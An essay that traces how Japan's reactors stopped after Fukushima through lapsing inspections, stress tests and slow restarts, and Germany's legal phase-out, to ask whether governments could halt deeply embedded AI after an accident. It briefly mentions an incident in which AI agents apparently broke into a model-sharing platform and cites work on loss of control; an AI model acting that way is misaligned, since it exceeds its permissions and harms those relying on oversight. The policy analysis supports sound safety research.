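# The nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany after Fukushima, and what they imply about halting AI after an accident

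## The accident, the two countries' reliance on nuclear power, and the question about AI

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan. By September 2013 Japan had no reactors running. Germany had no such accident, but in 2011 it passed a law to close its own reactors. When the accident happened, both countries were getting between a fifth and a third of their electricity from nuclear power. Few technologies in such heavy use have been shut down after an accident, so the two shutdowns are useful evidence about whether governments would switch off artificial intelligence (AI) systems after an accident once an economy had come to depend on them.

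### The accident at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake struck at 14:46 local time with a magnitude of 9.0 and shook the ground for more than two minutes. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1 to 3, were running, and the other three were down for refuelling and maintenance. When sensors detected the ground motion, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed.

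A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Cooling systems have to carry this "decay heat" away, and most of those at Fukushima Daiichi needed electricity for their pumps or controls. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started up. About 40 minutes later the first tsunami wave arrived, and the seawalls, designed for a tsunami of 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes after that, another wave reached 14 or 15 metres. It flooded the reactor and turbine buildings and knocked out most of the electrical systems, so the operators lost almost all control over Units 1 to 3.

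The fuel in all three units overheated and melted, and the containment vessels around the reactors failed. Hydrogen exploded inside three of the reactor buildings. Radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, but later advised them to leave too. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and many still could not go back in 2015. The earthquake and tsunami themselves killed more than 15,000 people.

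The IAEA put much of the blame on Japanese plant operators' assumption that their reactors were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had made trial calculations before 2011 that gave flood heights similar to the ones that came, but it was still evaluating them when the wave hit and had taken no extra precautions. This probably mattered a good deal to what followed. Because the regulator had never required operators to re-examine such hazards, people had grounds to wonder about every reactor it had approved, not just those at one old plant, even though the running reactors at four other plants along the same coast had shut down safely.

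### What Japan and Germany relied on

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity. Only the United States and France produced more nuclear power, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Japan restarts first nuclear reactor under new safety rules* (2015). When the last running reactor stopped in May 2012, Japan was without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years (*Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2024*, 2024). Japan also had little domestic fuel to use instead, as it imports virtually all the coal, oil and gas it burns (EIA, *Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan has restarted 14 nuclear reactors*, 2025).

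Germany had 17 reactors. *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2010* (Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), a status report for the federal radiation protection office, gives their 2010 output as 140.5 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was 22.6% of all the electricity generated in the country. Nuclear power's share of the public supply, which excludes electricity that companies generate for their own use, was 24.6%, presumably the source of the common phrase "a quarter". Lignite, a soft brown coal, supplied slightly more than the reactors, at 23.7% of all generation, and renewable sources supplied 16.5%.

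The plant-by-plant table in the same report shows that two of Germany's 17 reactors, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, generated no electricity in 2010, so the country was already relying on only 15 before the accident.

In early 2011, neither Japan's nor Germany's nuclear fleet looked close to its end. A 2002 German law required an eventual exit from nuclear power, but an amendment that took effect in December 2010 gave each reactor another eight or fourteen years of operation, depending on its age. The Fukushima accident happened three months later. Germany's nuclear output was 140.6 terawatt-hours in 2010 and zero in both 2024 and 2025, according to official statistics compiled by AG Energiebilanzen in *Bruttostromerzeugung in Deutschland nach Energieträgern* (2026). Japan's nuclear output fell faster but then partly recovered, and nuclear power supplied about 6% of the country's electricity in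 2023.

### What it takes to lose a power source

Nuclear power's share of a country's annual electricity is a poor guide to how hard it will be to do without the reactors, because a grid has to be balanced moment by moment. The US Department of Energy explains that if generation, demand and trade with neighbouring grids fall out of balance, the system's frequency drifts from its set value. Operators therefore adjust the output of power plants throughout the day to match demand.

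Electricity demand never falls below the base load, which is what hospitals, factories, refrigerators and the like draw around the clock. Its daily maximum is called peak demand. A plant can fail without warning, or demand can exceed the forecast (Energy Security Studies Program, University of Georgia, 2026), so grid operators keep spare capacity, meaning plants that sit idle most of the time but can run when needed.

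The industry usually measures this cushion by the reserve margin, which EIA's *Reserve electric generating capacity helps keep the lights on* (2012) defines as capacity minus expected peak demand, divided by expected peak demand. A hypothetical country that expects a peak of 100 gigawatts and has plants able to deliver 115 has a reserve margin of 15%. If it halts 20 gigawatts of reactors, it has 95 left and the margin falls to minus 5%. It would still have enough power during most hours, because demand is usually well below the peak. But when demand peaks on the hottest afternoon of the summer, the country would have to import power, get people to use less, or cut some of them off.

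Texas came close to a blackout in August 2011 without halting anything. Forecasters had expected demand to peak at 64,964 megawatts, but a heat wave pushed it to 68,294, about 5% higher, and the operators had to use nearly all their reserves. A country that shuts down a much larger share of its capacity needs either large reserves beforehand or a quick way to cut demand.

Reactors are expensive to build and cheap to run. The World Nuclear Association, in *Economics of Nuclear Power*, estimates that capital accounts for at least 60% of the lifetime cost of electricity from a new reactor, and that fuel costs between a fifth and a quarter of what it does for a modern gas plant. The association represents the nuclear industry and has an interest in the comparison, but few dispute the general pattern of high building costs and low running costs.

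The owner of an existing reactor has already paid to build it. Halting it saves a little uranium, but somebody then has to buy a lot of gas or coal to replace its electricity. This gives the owner a strong reason to want it restarted, and customers have one too if the fuel costs are passed on to them. A gas plant usually takes about two years to build and a reactor more than five, so a country that stops its reactors within weeks or months must at first rely on the other plants it already has.

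### The question about AI

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to do little until something goes visibly wrong. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning an accident that shows a technology's danger without being catastrophic itself. *Warning shots* (2026), a blog post that argues against waiting for one, says people usually picture something like Chernobyl or the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also counts a much milder case, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

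An online reference entry, *Warning shot*, defines the term as a global catastrophe that happens to make people more careful about later ones, but mentions that others use it more broadly. Fukushima would not meet the strict definition, but it fits the broader, ordinary one well enough, since it frightened people in countries that it did not physically harm.

An AI accident bad enough to frighten governments may come too late to serve as the warning shot some people hope for, because too much may already depend on AI for anyone to turn it off. AI would by then be an embedded technology, one that other activities rely on every day, so stopping it would hurt many people besides its makers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI infrastructure could become like the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost.

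*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation could keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the job, and rehearsed procedures for the changeover would all make an interruption less disruptive, roughly as spare capacity does for a power grid.

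Some of the reluctance to switch off AI would come from concern for money and reputation rather than the need to keep services going. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists companies that would lose revenue, powerful investors who want returns, and decision-makers who have staked their reputations on a project and would rather not see its faults. An electricity company with a finished reactor has much the same motives.

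Nuclear analysts had the same worry about reactors. On 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake, *After Fukushima* (Acton, Dalton and colleagues, 2011) warned that a major accident could cause a supply crisis in a country highly dependent on nuclear power, and that overdependence might push leaders to keep reactors running in unsafe conditions. The worry was reasonable, but Japan ended up with every reactor off, and Germany chose to give up a source that provided nearly a quarter of its power. So dependence at that level does not always prevent a halt.

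It is much less clear how far this carries over to AI. Japan and Germany shut down one kind of power plant while other kinds kept supplying the same grid, so a factory owner in Osaka or Stuttgart didn't need to know where the electricity came from. If something else can do the work that AI does in daily use, as other plants did the work of the reactors, the two shutdowns are encouraging for anyone who wants a halt to be possible. But they provide little evidence about halting AI if it is more like the grid itself, which neither country switched off.

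### Three acts that people call stopping

Some confusion in this debate comes from people using "stop" to mean ending new construction, suspending operation, or closing something permanently. Countries have done all three with nuclear power, and the costs differ a great deal.

A ban on new construction leaves every existing plant running. In 2011 Switzerland, which generated over a third of its electricity from reactors, decided to build no more but to let the existing ones run to the end of their lives. The EIA expected the last to close by 2034 (*Nuclear power has a significant role in the European power generation mix*, 2011). Germany had banned new reactors years before the accident. The governing parties' 2009 coalition agreement kept the ban but promised to extend the lives of existing reactors.

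The AI counterpart is to end the training of more capable models. Training is making a model, and inference is running the finished model for its users. The best-known proposal of this kind is a 2023 open letter, which Reason (2023) quotes and criticises. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People already using GPT-4 could have continued to use it.

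The downside of a pause lies in the future. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, on the grounds that most later progress would depend on the technology. That may be right as an argument about growth, but it differs from the argument about embedded technology, because hardly anyone in 1880 had electric light that a pause could take away.

Suspending operation immediately takes away something people are using. A reactor is idled when its owner keeps it shut but maintained so that it can restart, as happened to most of Japan's reactors. A moratorium is a suspension that a government announces as temporary. For AI, the equivalent is suspending inference. The developer keeps the model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work, but users get no answers from it. This would be physically far easier to undo than idling a reactor, which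 needs cooling and a trained staff for as long as it is shut. But everyone who had built the model into their work would have to do without it.

Permanent closure leaves no option to restart later. Germany's phase-out was of this kind, with closing dates fixed by law. For AI, it would mean withdrawing models from use for good, and a government that wanted to be sure of this would presumably have to see the weights deleted. Even that may be easier to undo than dismantling a reactor, because a replacement reactor takes years to build, whereas somebody may have kept a copy of the model on a set of disks.

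Proposals for AI often combine these acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, also calls for governments to build the legal and technical means for a Halt in advance, which it terms an "Off Switch". *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also calls for a halt, but to advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, which seems to leave existing models in service.

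Political support for one of these acts is weak evidence of support for another. In 2011 Switzerland gave up reactors it had not yet built, so it did not immediately have to replace any electricity. When Japan's reactors shut down, utilities had to replace power that their customers were already using. After an AI accident, a government could likewise forbid the next training run while allowing every existing model to stay in use.

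## How Japan's reactors came to a stop without a general shutdown order

No government ordered every Japanese nuclear plant to shut down. Most of the reactors went offline for routine inspections, on dates unrelated to the accident, and then stayed offline. Short accounts tend to describe the halt as a single act. DW's *Japanese anti-nuke rally* (2012) mentions in passing that "Japan shut down its atomic stations", and the EIA's *Japan has restarted five nuclear power reactors in 2018* (2018) says the country suspended its whole fleet in 2013 for mandatory safety checks.

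The best record is a unit-by-unit table kept by an industry association, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), in *日本の原子力発電所の運転状況（福島事故以降の推移）* (2012). It lists what each of the 54 reactors was doing when the earthquake struck and when its later inspection began. Sorting the units by how they came to be off on 5 May 2012, the first day without nuclear power, gives this:

| Why the reactor was off | Reactors |
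|---|---|
| It stood at Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini, Onagawa or Tokai 2, on the coast that the tsunami hit | 14 |
| The prime minister asked its owner to stop it (Hamaoka) | 3 |
| It was already down for inspection or repairs on 11 March 2011 and did not restart | 12 |
| It ran on after the earthquake until its next inspection and did not restart | 25 |

So the disaster and the government between them account for 17 reactors, and the inspection calendar for the other 37.

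### Periodic inspection, and the fleet on 11 March 2011

Japanese law required every power reactor to shut down for a periodic inspection within 13 months of resuming commercial operation after the previous one. The rule was in the Electricity Business Act, the general law on power companies, and moved to the nuclear safety law only after the accident, according to the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization's *Operational Status of Nuclear Facilities in Japan* (2013). The shutdown usually lasted a couple of months, during which the owner also refuelled the reactor. Towards the end of the inspection, the reactor ran on a trial basis, and it resumed normal operation once the industry ministry certified the inspection as complete.

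Before the accident, Japan's reactors often went offline and came back. In each month of 2010, the fleet produced between 62% and 73% of what it would have produced running constantly at full power.

When the earthquake struck, 37 of Japan's 54 reactors were running, two of them in trial operation at the end of an inspection. Three of the other 17, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the opposite coast, had been off since an earthquake in 2007. The earthquake stopped ten of the running reactors and another that was starting up. That left 27 running, half the fleet, all at plants the tsunami had not damaged. One of these, Ohi 3 in Fukui Prefecture, shut down for inspection on 18 March, a week after the earthquake.

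### The request to close Hamaoka

The government came closest to ordering a shutdown on 6 May 2011, when Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that he had asked Chubu Electric, the utility for the region around Nagoya, to suspend every reactor at one plant, Hamaoka. Units 4 and 5 were running, and Unit 3 was down for inspection. Government seismologists had estimated an 87% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the area within 30 years, and Kan wanted the plant shut down until it had better defences, such as a seawall.

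When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan conceded that the law gave him no power to order a shutdown: "I have simply made a request," he said, according to the transcript from the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet. He said he would keep trying to persuade the company if it refused.

Chubu complied with the request. Its board held an emergency meeting the day after the request to discuss whether it could make up the lost capacity, and a senior official said the request "carries the weight close to an order", according to *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. Unit 4 stopped on 13 May and Unit 5 the day after. Chubu was a regional monopoly that needed the government's permission to raise household prices, so it presumably wanted to avoid a public fight with the prime minister two months after Fukushima.

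Kan insisted that Hamaoka was a special case. *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months After March 11th 2011* (Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues, 2014), a Cambridge working paper with funding from the reactor builder Areva, argues that the closure "snowballed". It says governors elsewhere began to ask why their own reactors were safe if Hamaoka was not, and withheld agreement to restarts. That is plausible, but Kan's request can hardly have been the only cause. Genkai 3, in southern Japan, had gone into inspection in December 2010 and was still off when he made the request, so restarts had probably begun to stall already.

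### The stress tests of July 2011

For the first few months, the government tried to restart reactors. On 30 March the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) told utilities to take emergency measures against a Fukushima-type loss of power. By 6 May it had checked the quick measures, such as stationing generator trucks at the plants, and the plans for slower ones, such as building seawalls. METI described this sequence in a reply to Shiga Prefecture, *「国民的理解のための原発政策への提言」に対する再回答について* (2012).

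In late June the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, went to Saga Prefecture to ask for the restart of two reactors at Genkai. The mayor of the host town had agreed, and the governor was about to decide. According to Kyodo News' *Japan's idled nuclear reactors need to pass new safety assessment* (2011), these would have been the first reactors to restart since the earthquake.

Then, in early July, the government announced a new round of safety checks, which it called stress tests after a similar exercise in Europe. The governor said the Genkai plan "completely blew up", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan to conduct nuclear plant 'stress tests' amid safety concerns*. The mayor, who had already told the utility it could go ahead, talked of withdrawing his approval.

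A stress test is a calculation, mostly done on computers. The operator assumes a bad situation, such as a reactor at full power with its spent-fuel pool full, and works out how large an earthquake or flood would damage the fuel and which safety system would fail first. The government set up two stages. Reactors that had finished an inspection had to go through the first before restarting. The second stage was more thorough and covered every reactor, and its results would determine whether running reactors could keep operating.

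Asahi Shimbun's *New nuclear tests the product of political infighting* describes the tests as a cabinet compromise between Kaieda, who wanted idle reactors back quickly, and Kan, who wanted tests as strict as the European Union's. A source close to Kan called the result "new standards that do not solve any problem". On the day of the announcement, officials at the two safety bodies involved could not explain the method or the timetable.

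None of it had a basis in law. In a joint statement of 11 July, *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*, the three responsible ministers, Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011), affirmed that the running reactors complied with the law and that the stopped ones were also in a safe condition under the law. They said they were adding assessments that the law did not require because of public doubt.

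Ten days later, Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said still more explicitly that the law had not changed (*Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)*, Cabinet, 2011). The industry minister could approve a restart once the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator inside his ministry, had confirmed that the reactor was safe. The law did not require local governments to agree either, though utilities and ministers sought their agreement. Edano would not quite call the tests a condition for restarting, but the cabinet treated them as one.

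The tests went slowly. The owner of Ohi 3 submitted its results on 28 October 2011. NISA passed them to a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, in February 2012, and the commission finished its check on 23 March. By mid-April utilities had submitted results for 18 reactors, and only Ohi 3 and Ohi 4 had passed both reviews.

### How fast a fleet runs down

In July 2011, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear stress tests begin for Japan* (2011) pointed out that because inspections fall due at fixed intervals, every reactor would be offline by the middle of 2012 if no restarts were authorised.

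If 13 reactors are running and each must stop 13 months after its last inspection, with the dates spread evenly, one reactor must stop every month. If none restarts, ten are still running after three months (77%), seven after six months (54%) and one after twelve (8%). In general, the share still running after *t* months is 1 − *t*/13.

Japan had 27 reactors running just after the earthquake. The next table compares the number the formula gives, starting from those 27, with the number actually running on the 11th of each month. The actual figures come from the dates in JAIF's table, except the one for July 2011, which is calculated from Asahi Shimbun's count of idle reactors. JAIF gives no stopping date for Ohi 1, so the actual figures for summer 2011 may be off by one.

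| 11th of the month | Formula | Actually running |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 (just after the earthquake) | 27 | 27 |
| April | 25 | 26 |
| May | 23 | 23 |
| June | 21 | 20 |
| July | 19 | 19 |
| August | 17 | 16 |
| September | 15 | 11 |
| October | 12 | 11 |
| November | 10 | 11 |
| December | 8 | 9 |
| January 2012 | 6 | 6 |
| February | 4 | 3 |
| March | 2 | 2 |
| April | 0 | 1 |
| May | 0 | 0 |

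The fit is very close for such a crude formula. After three, six and twelve months the real shares were 74%, 41% and 7%. The one large gap, in September 2011, has two causes. Two Hamaoka reactors had already shut down at Kan's request, although their inspections did not begin until January and March 2012. Inspections were also clustered, with eight reactors shutting down between 21 July and 4 September and then none for more than eleven weeks.

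The number of operating reactors fell by about two a month, the rate at which inspections came due. If separate decisions to close reactors had driven the halt, the number should have dropped after particular events, such as the Hamaoka announcement or the launch of the stress tests. Only the two Hamaoka units fit that pattern.

The last reactor running was Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido. It had resumed generating only four days before the earthquake, in a trial run at the end of an inspection, so it was near the start of its operating cycle when the earthquake struck. Hokkaido Electric stopped it on 5 May 2012.

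### Why the halt needed no decision

Reactors had been stopping under the inspection rule for years and then restarting, so the rule alone cannot explain the halt. After March 2011, a restart needed the agreement of several people who were in no hurry to give it, and they could keep a reactor off by doing nothing.

If Japanese reactors had instead held open-ended permission to run, Kan would have needed a legal power he had just told reporters he lacked in order to stop the 25 that ran until their inspections. Otherwise, he could have repeated the Hamaoka request at ten more plants, without the 87% earthquake forecast to support it, and hoped that every owner agreed. The public would then have blamed him for any blackout in Osaka.

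Because of the inspection rule, he didn't have to do any of this. The reactors shut down anyway, and the political risk shifted to whoever approved a restart, who would have to answer for a second accident. A cautious politician does nothing, which keeps reactors running if their permission to operate is open-ended but keeps them off if it has lapsed.

Japanese officials were much more lenient with reactors that were already running. Idle reactors had to pass a stress test before restarting, while running ones could keep operating in the meantime, and every running reactor outside Hamaoka did so until its inspection. On 17 August 2011, during the freeze on restarts, the industry ministry certified Tomari 3, which let it move from trial running to normal service. Certifying a reactor that was already supplying Hokkaido with power was presumably easier than switching on an identical idle one.

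Any embedded technology that needed new permission every year or so would gradually shut down in the same way if the permissions stopped coming. To halt a technology that doesn't need renewed permission, such as AI, a government would have to order a general shutdown, which Japan's government never did.

The cabinet did choose to add the stress tests just as two reactors were about to return to service. Without that choice, the number of reactors running might well have levelled off above zero. But ministers could make it without intending a nationwide halt, and Kaieda, at least, was working to prevent one.

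### The restart of Ohi 3 and 4

The first period with no reactors running lasted two months. Yoshihiko Noda, who had succeeded Kan as prime minister, wanted Ohi 3 and 4 running before demand peaked in the summer, and the effort this took shows how hard it had become to restart reactors.

In April 2012 Noda and three other ministers agreed on safety criteria for restarts. In its reply to Shiga, METI stressed that the ministers had only rearranged measures from the previous year and had added nothing technical. On 14 May the Ohi town council voted 11 to 1 in favour of a restart, according to the EIA's *Japan's use of thermal generation is up since March 2011* (2012). The governor of Fukui then wanted the prime minister to make the case to the nation himself.

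Noda did so in a speech on 8 June, published as *Press Conference by Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2012). He argued that Ohi could now survive a total loss of power without core damage. He warned that the Kansai region, which includes Osaka, would otherwise be 15% short of electricity that summer, a bigger gap than eastern Japan had faced the year before. Power cuts, he said, would put some people out of work and endanger the lives of others. He refused to present the restart as a summer stopgap, and claimed that "Japanese society will not be able to function" if nuclear power stayed off for good.

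The safety case was open to criticism. Noda himself called the standards provisional and promised to review them once Japan had a new regulator. Williamson (2012), in *Largest Demonstrations in Half a Century*, an account sympathetic to the protesters, reports that the government had declared that meeting 15 of the standards' 30 provisions was enough. When a parliamentary commission questioned the head of NISA about this, he said it had been a political decision. The plant was not due to get a filtered vent, which limits the release of radioactive material in an accident, until 2015, or a higher tsunami wall until 2016.

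The government gave the final go-ahead on 16 June. Ohi 3 started up on 1 July, began generating on 5 July and reached full power on 9 July, and JAIF recorded the start of Ohi 4 on 18 July.

Protesters had been gathering outside the prime minister's residence every week since late March. By the organisers' figures, the crowd grew from 300 at the first gathering to about 45,000 on 22 June. For 29 June, *Even Noda startled by size of anti-nuclear protest outside his office* gives the organisers' estimate of 150,000 to 180,000 and the police estimate of 17,000. A newspaper poll found that 71% of people saw no need to rush restarts.

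The protests did not stop the restart, but they show how having to make a decision exposes a government to opposition. Over the previous year, some two dozen reactors had shut down one at a time for maintenance scheduled months in advance, so supporters of nuclear power had no single decision to protest. When Noda ordered the restart, he gave opponents of nuclear power a specific decision to protest and a person to hold responsible.

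### The new regulator and the second zero

Meanwhile parliament was replacing NISA, which had been discredited because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) passed on 20 June 2012, and the agency opened on 19 September. The NRA rewrote the safety rules, and the new ones took effect on 8 July 2013, the date of its notice *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013). They were stricter on earthquakes, tsunamis and the complete loss of power at a plant, and they also covered severe accidents and deliberate attacks. Every reactor had to meet them before it could restart, as the EIA's *Japan's fossil-fueled generation remains high because of continuing nuclear plant outages* (2013) had explained a few months before they took effect.

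For more than two years, idle reactors had stayed off for political reasons, although the law allowed them to restart. From July 2013, no reactor could legally restart until it had passed the NRA's review.

The NRA was founded to be tougher than the previous regulator, but it still did not stop the two reactors that were running. In June 2013 it found "no problem immediately posing serious threat to the safety" of Ohi 3 and 4 and let them run until their next inspection without passing the new standards, as *NRA gives pass to 2 Oi nuke reactors* reported. Some of their equipment fell short of the new rules, and the NRA gave the owner, Kansai Electric, until the end of the month to fix it (World Nuclear News' *Ohi OK as restart applicants line up*).

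Ohi 3 shut down for a scheduled inspection at the start of September and Ohi 4 followed about two weeks later, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the second time. This lasted almost two years, and Japanese society kept functioning, though at considerable expense.

Four utilities had by then applied to restart 12 reactors. Finlayson (2013), in *Zero Nuclear Power in Japan as Mandatory Inspection Shutdowns Kick In*, reported that the NRA expected to take about six months to review the first few, so at best they could return by the end of 2013. Sendai 1, on Kyushu, was the first of them to restart, on 11 August 2015. At that point, according to the EIA, the NRA had approved five reactors and was still reviewing applications for another 19.

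## Why restarting Japan's reactors has taken more than a decade

Japan's governments have wanted to restart the reactors since the Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in December 2012. In the national energy plan of February 2025, the government promised to "make maximum use of nuclear power". But by October 2026, only 15 reactors had restarted under the new safety rules, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview on the website Nippon.com. Nine restarted between 2015 and 2018, and the other six between 2021 and 2026.

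Forecasters and politicians kept expecting something faster. In July 2016 the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan thought that 19 reactors could be back by March 2018, but only five had returned to commercial operation by then. In 2022 the prime minister announced that nine would restart by the winter and seven more by the following summer, which did not happen either. Both episodes appear in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, which also gives the status of each reactor. With later news about the Hamaoka plant added, its list accounts for the 54 reactors of early 2011 like this:

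| Status in October 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Restarted under the 2013 safety rules | 15 |
| Owner applied for a safety review, but the reactor has not restarted | 8 |
| Owner applied and then withdrew (Hamaoka 3 and 4) | 2 |
| Still classed as operable, but the owner never applied | 8 |
| Closed for good | 21 |

Tsuruga 2, one of the eight reactors in the second row, has poor prospects of restarting. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) concluded in July 2024 that the reactor fails the safety standards because an active fault runs beneath it.

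The closures include the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, but many of the others were small, old units that the earthquake had not damaged. Meeting the new rules costs between $700 million and $1 billion per reactor, whatever its size, so the owner of a 320-megawatt unit pays about three times as much per megawatt as the owner of a 1,000-megawatt one. In March 2015, just after the government made closure easier by letting companies spread the cost of decommissioning over ten years, utilities gave up five reactors. All were about 40 years old, and the largest had a capacity of 529 megawatts. A good part of Japan's idled fleet thus closed permanently without a law like Germany's.

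### The regulator's review

In 2013 the NRA expected each of its first reviews to take about six months. Sendai 1, the quickest, took 14 months from application to approval of the basic design, and another 11 to restart. The same approval took more than six years for Onagawa 2, almost eight for Shimane 2, and twelve for Tomari 3. Tomari 1 and 2, whose owner applied with the first group in July 2013, were still under review in 2026.

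The three parts of the review cover the basic design, the detailed design and the rules for operating the plant. Inspections follow, both before and after start-up. The basic design tends to take the longest, presumably because it settles how strong an earthquake and how high a tsunami the plant must survive. If the NRA rejects the owner's figure for either, the engineers have to redo much of the work that depends on it.

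The NRA can impose new requirements even on reactors it has already approved. In May 2019 it ordered Kansai Electric, the utility for the Osaka region, to modify seven reactors because of a new analysis of how the volcano Mount Daisen might erupt. Construction problems can also cause delays. The NRA approved the basic design of Tokai 2 in September 2018, but in 2023 the owner discovered defects in the foundations of its new seawall. The news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026) that the company now expects to finish its safety work in February 2029 instead of December 2026.

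Boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, have taken longer to restart than pressurised-water reactors. The first 12 reactors to return were all pressurised-water reactors, most of them in western Japan, and no boiling-water reactor restarted until Onagawa 2 did in October 2024. Boiling-water reactors must have a filtered vent to relieve pressure in an accident. Using the vent would release some radioactivity, so under the usual agreements the prefecture has to approve its installation.

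Even a government in favour of nuclear power could do little to speed this up, because it could not order the NRA to approve a reactor. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide to the process from the industry ministry (METI), stresses that the NRA decides independently of government policy.

### Local consent

A reactor that has passed the review still needs, in practice, the consent of its host town and prefecture, although local governments have no legal authority over restarts (Nakazawa and Tatsumi 2021, *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'*). Their influence rests mostly on safety agreements with the power company, which normally require their consent to any significant change at the plant.

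Even a safety agreement may not clearly require local consent. The agreement for the Hamaoka plant does not clearly mention it, and only a supplementary document promises consultation. Yet before 2011, the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, took major changes to local governments in a fixed order, starting with the district of Sakura, where the reactors stand, followed by the host city, three neighbouring cities and finally the prefecture. A company that skipped a step would presumably have faced consequences later, because it has to deal with these governments for decades.

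After the accident, many more municipalities had reason to want a say in restarts. The government extended the emergency planning zone around each plant from 10 kilometres to 30, and most of the added towns had to write evacuation plans for reactors whose restart they had no power to block. Eight cities and towns lay within the zone around the Genkai plant in Saga Prefecture, in southern Japan. JAIF reports that four of their mayors opposed a restart and four accepted it, some with conditions. The prefecture's governor agreed to it anyway, but complained that nobody had made clear what a governor's agreement meant. Genkai 3 returned to commercial operation in May 2018.

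Municipalities near Hamaoka asked for the same standing as the host city. According to Nakazawa and Tatsumi, requiring all seven municipalities to consent would have made a restart almost impossible, and the agreement the municipalities signed with Chubu in 2016 did not require their consent. Campaigners in the prefecture had meanwhile collected more than 165,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal. Assemblies in Niigata, Miyagi and Ibaraki rejected similar proposals.

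In 2019 the two researchers sent a questionnaire to 5,000 residents of Shizuoka, Hamaoka's prefecture, and 2,052 replied. The respondents did not generally support the customary process. Many wanted a wider area to take part, including cities that use the electricity, and distrusted local governments and experts. Some of this must reflect opposition to nuclear power itself, because answers varied with people's views on the restart. But the complaint about the process has some merit. Host communities receive money for having a reactor, and The Japan Times (2016) reported that local leaders in Fukui had approved restarts there expecting government funding to resume.

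### The Takahama injunction

Residents who had no part in the consent process could still go to court. In the best-known case, a court in Fukui blocked the restart of Takahama 3 and 4 in April 2015 at the request of nine residents, although the NRA had cleared the two Kansai Electric reactors, which are in Fukui Prefecture. According to World Nuclear News' *Court halts restart of Takahama reactors*, the presiding judge thought the company had been too optimistic about the largest earthquake the plant might face. A later ruling lifted the block.

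By then a second case was under way in neighbouring Shiga Prefecture, part of which lies within 30 kilometres of the plant. World Nuclear News' *High court lifts Takahama injunction* reports that 29 Shiga residents asked the Otsu District Court for a temporary injunction in January 2015, and that Kansai Electric restarted Unit 3 on 29 January 2016 and Unit 4 on 26 February while the case was pending. An electrical fault shut Unit 4 down again three days later. On 9 March, after four hearings, Judge Yoshihiko Yamamoto prohibited the operation of both units.

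The court found problems with the reactors' design, their resistance to earthquakes, their protection against tsunamis and the evacuation plans. It held that the residents had reason to fear a violation of their personal rights and that the company had "not sufficiently explained that safety is secured", as quoted by JAIF. So even with the NRA's approval, the company also had to satisfy the court.

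Kansai Electric stopped Takahama Unit 3 the day after the Otsu District Court's order. No Japanese court had ever barred a utility from operating reactors that were online, according to JAIF's *Otsu District Court Once More Rules against Operation of Takahama-3 and -4* (2016). The order left only two reactors running in Japan (DW's *Otsu District Court orders nuclear reactors offline* (2016)).

A temporary injunction is powerful because it takes effect at once, unlike a judgment in an ordinary lawsuit. A court can suspend an injunction only if it causes damage that money cannot compensate for. JAIF reported that Kansai Electric put its losses at about 300 million yen a day and called the ruling scientifically baseless. The same judge refused to suspend the order in June, and the Otsu court upheld it in July. The company removed the fuel from both reactors in August.

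The Osaka High Court overturned the injunction on 28 March 2017 (Kansai Electric, *Decision on petition of appeal pertaining to temporary restraining order*, 2017). The residents chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court (Kyodo, 2017), and both reactors restarted. The injunction had kept them off for a little over a year, which cost Kansai Electric roughly 115 billion yen, based on the company's own figure for its daily losses.

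The governor of Fukui, Issei Nishikawa, was unhappy with the reversals, which he thought would reduce public trust in the courts and worry residents. For utilities, the case meant that one district judge could stop a reactor overnight, even after the reactor had gone through two and a half years of review.

### Deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities

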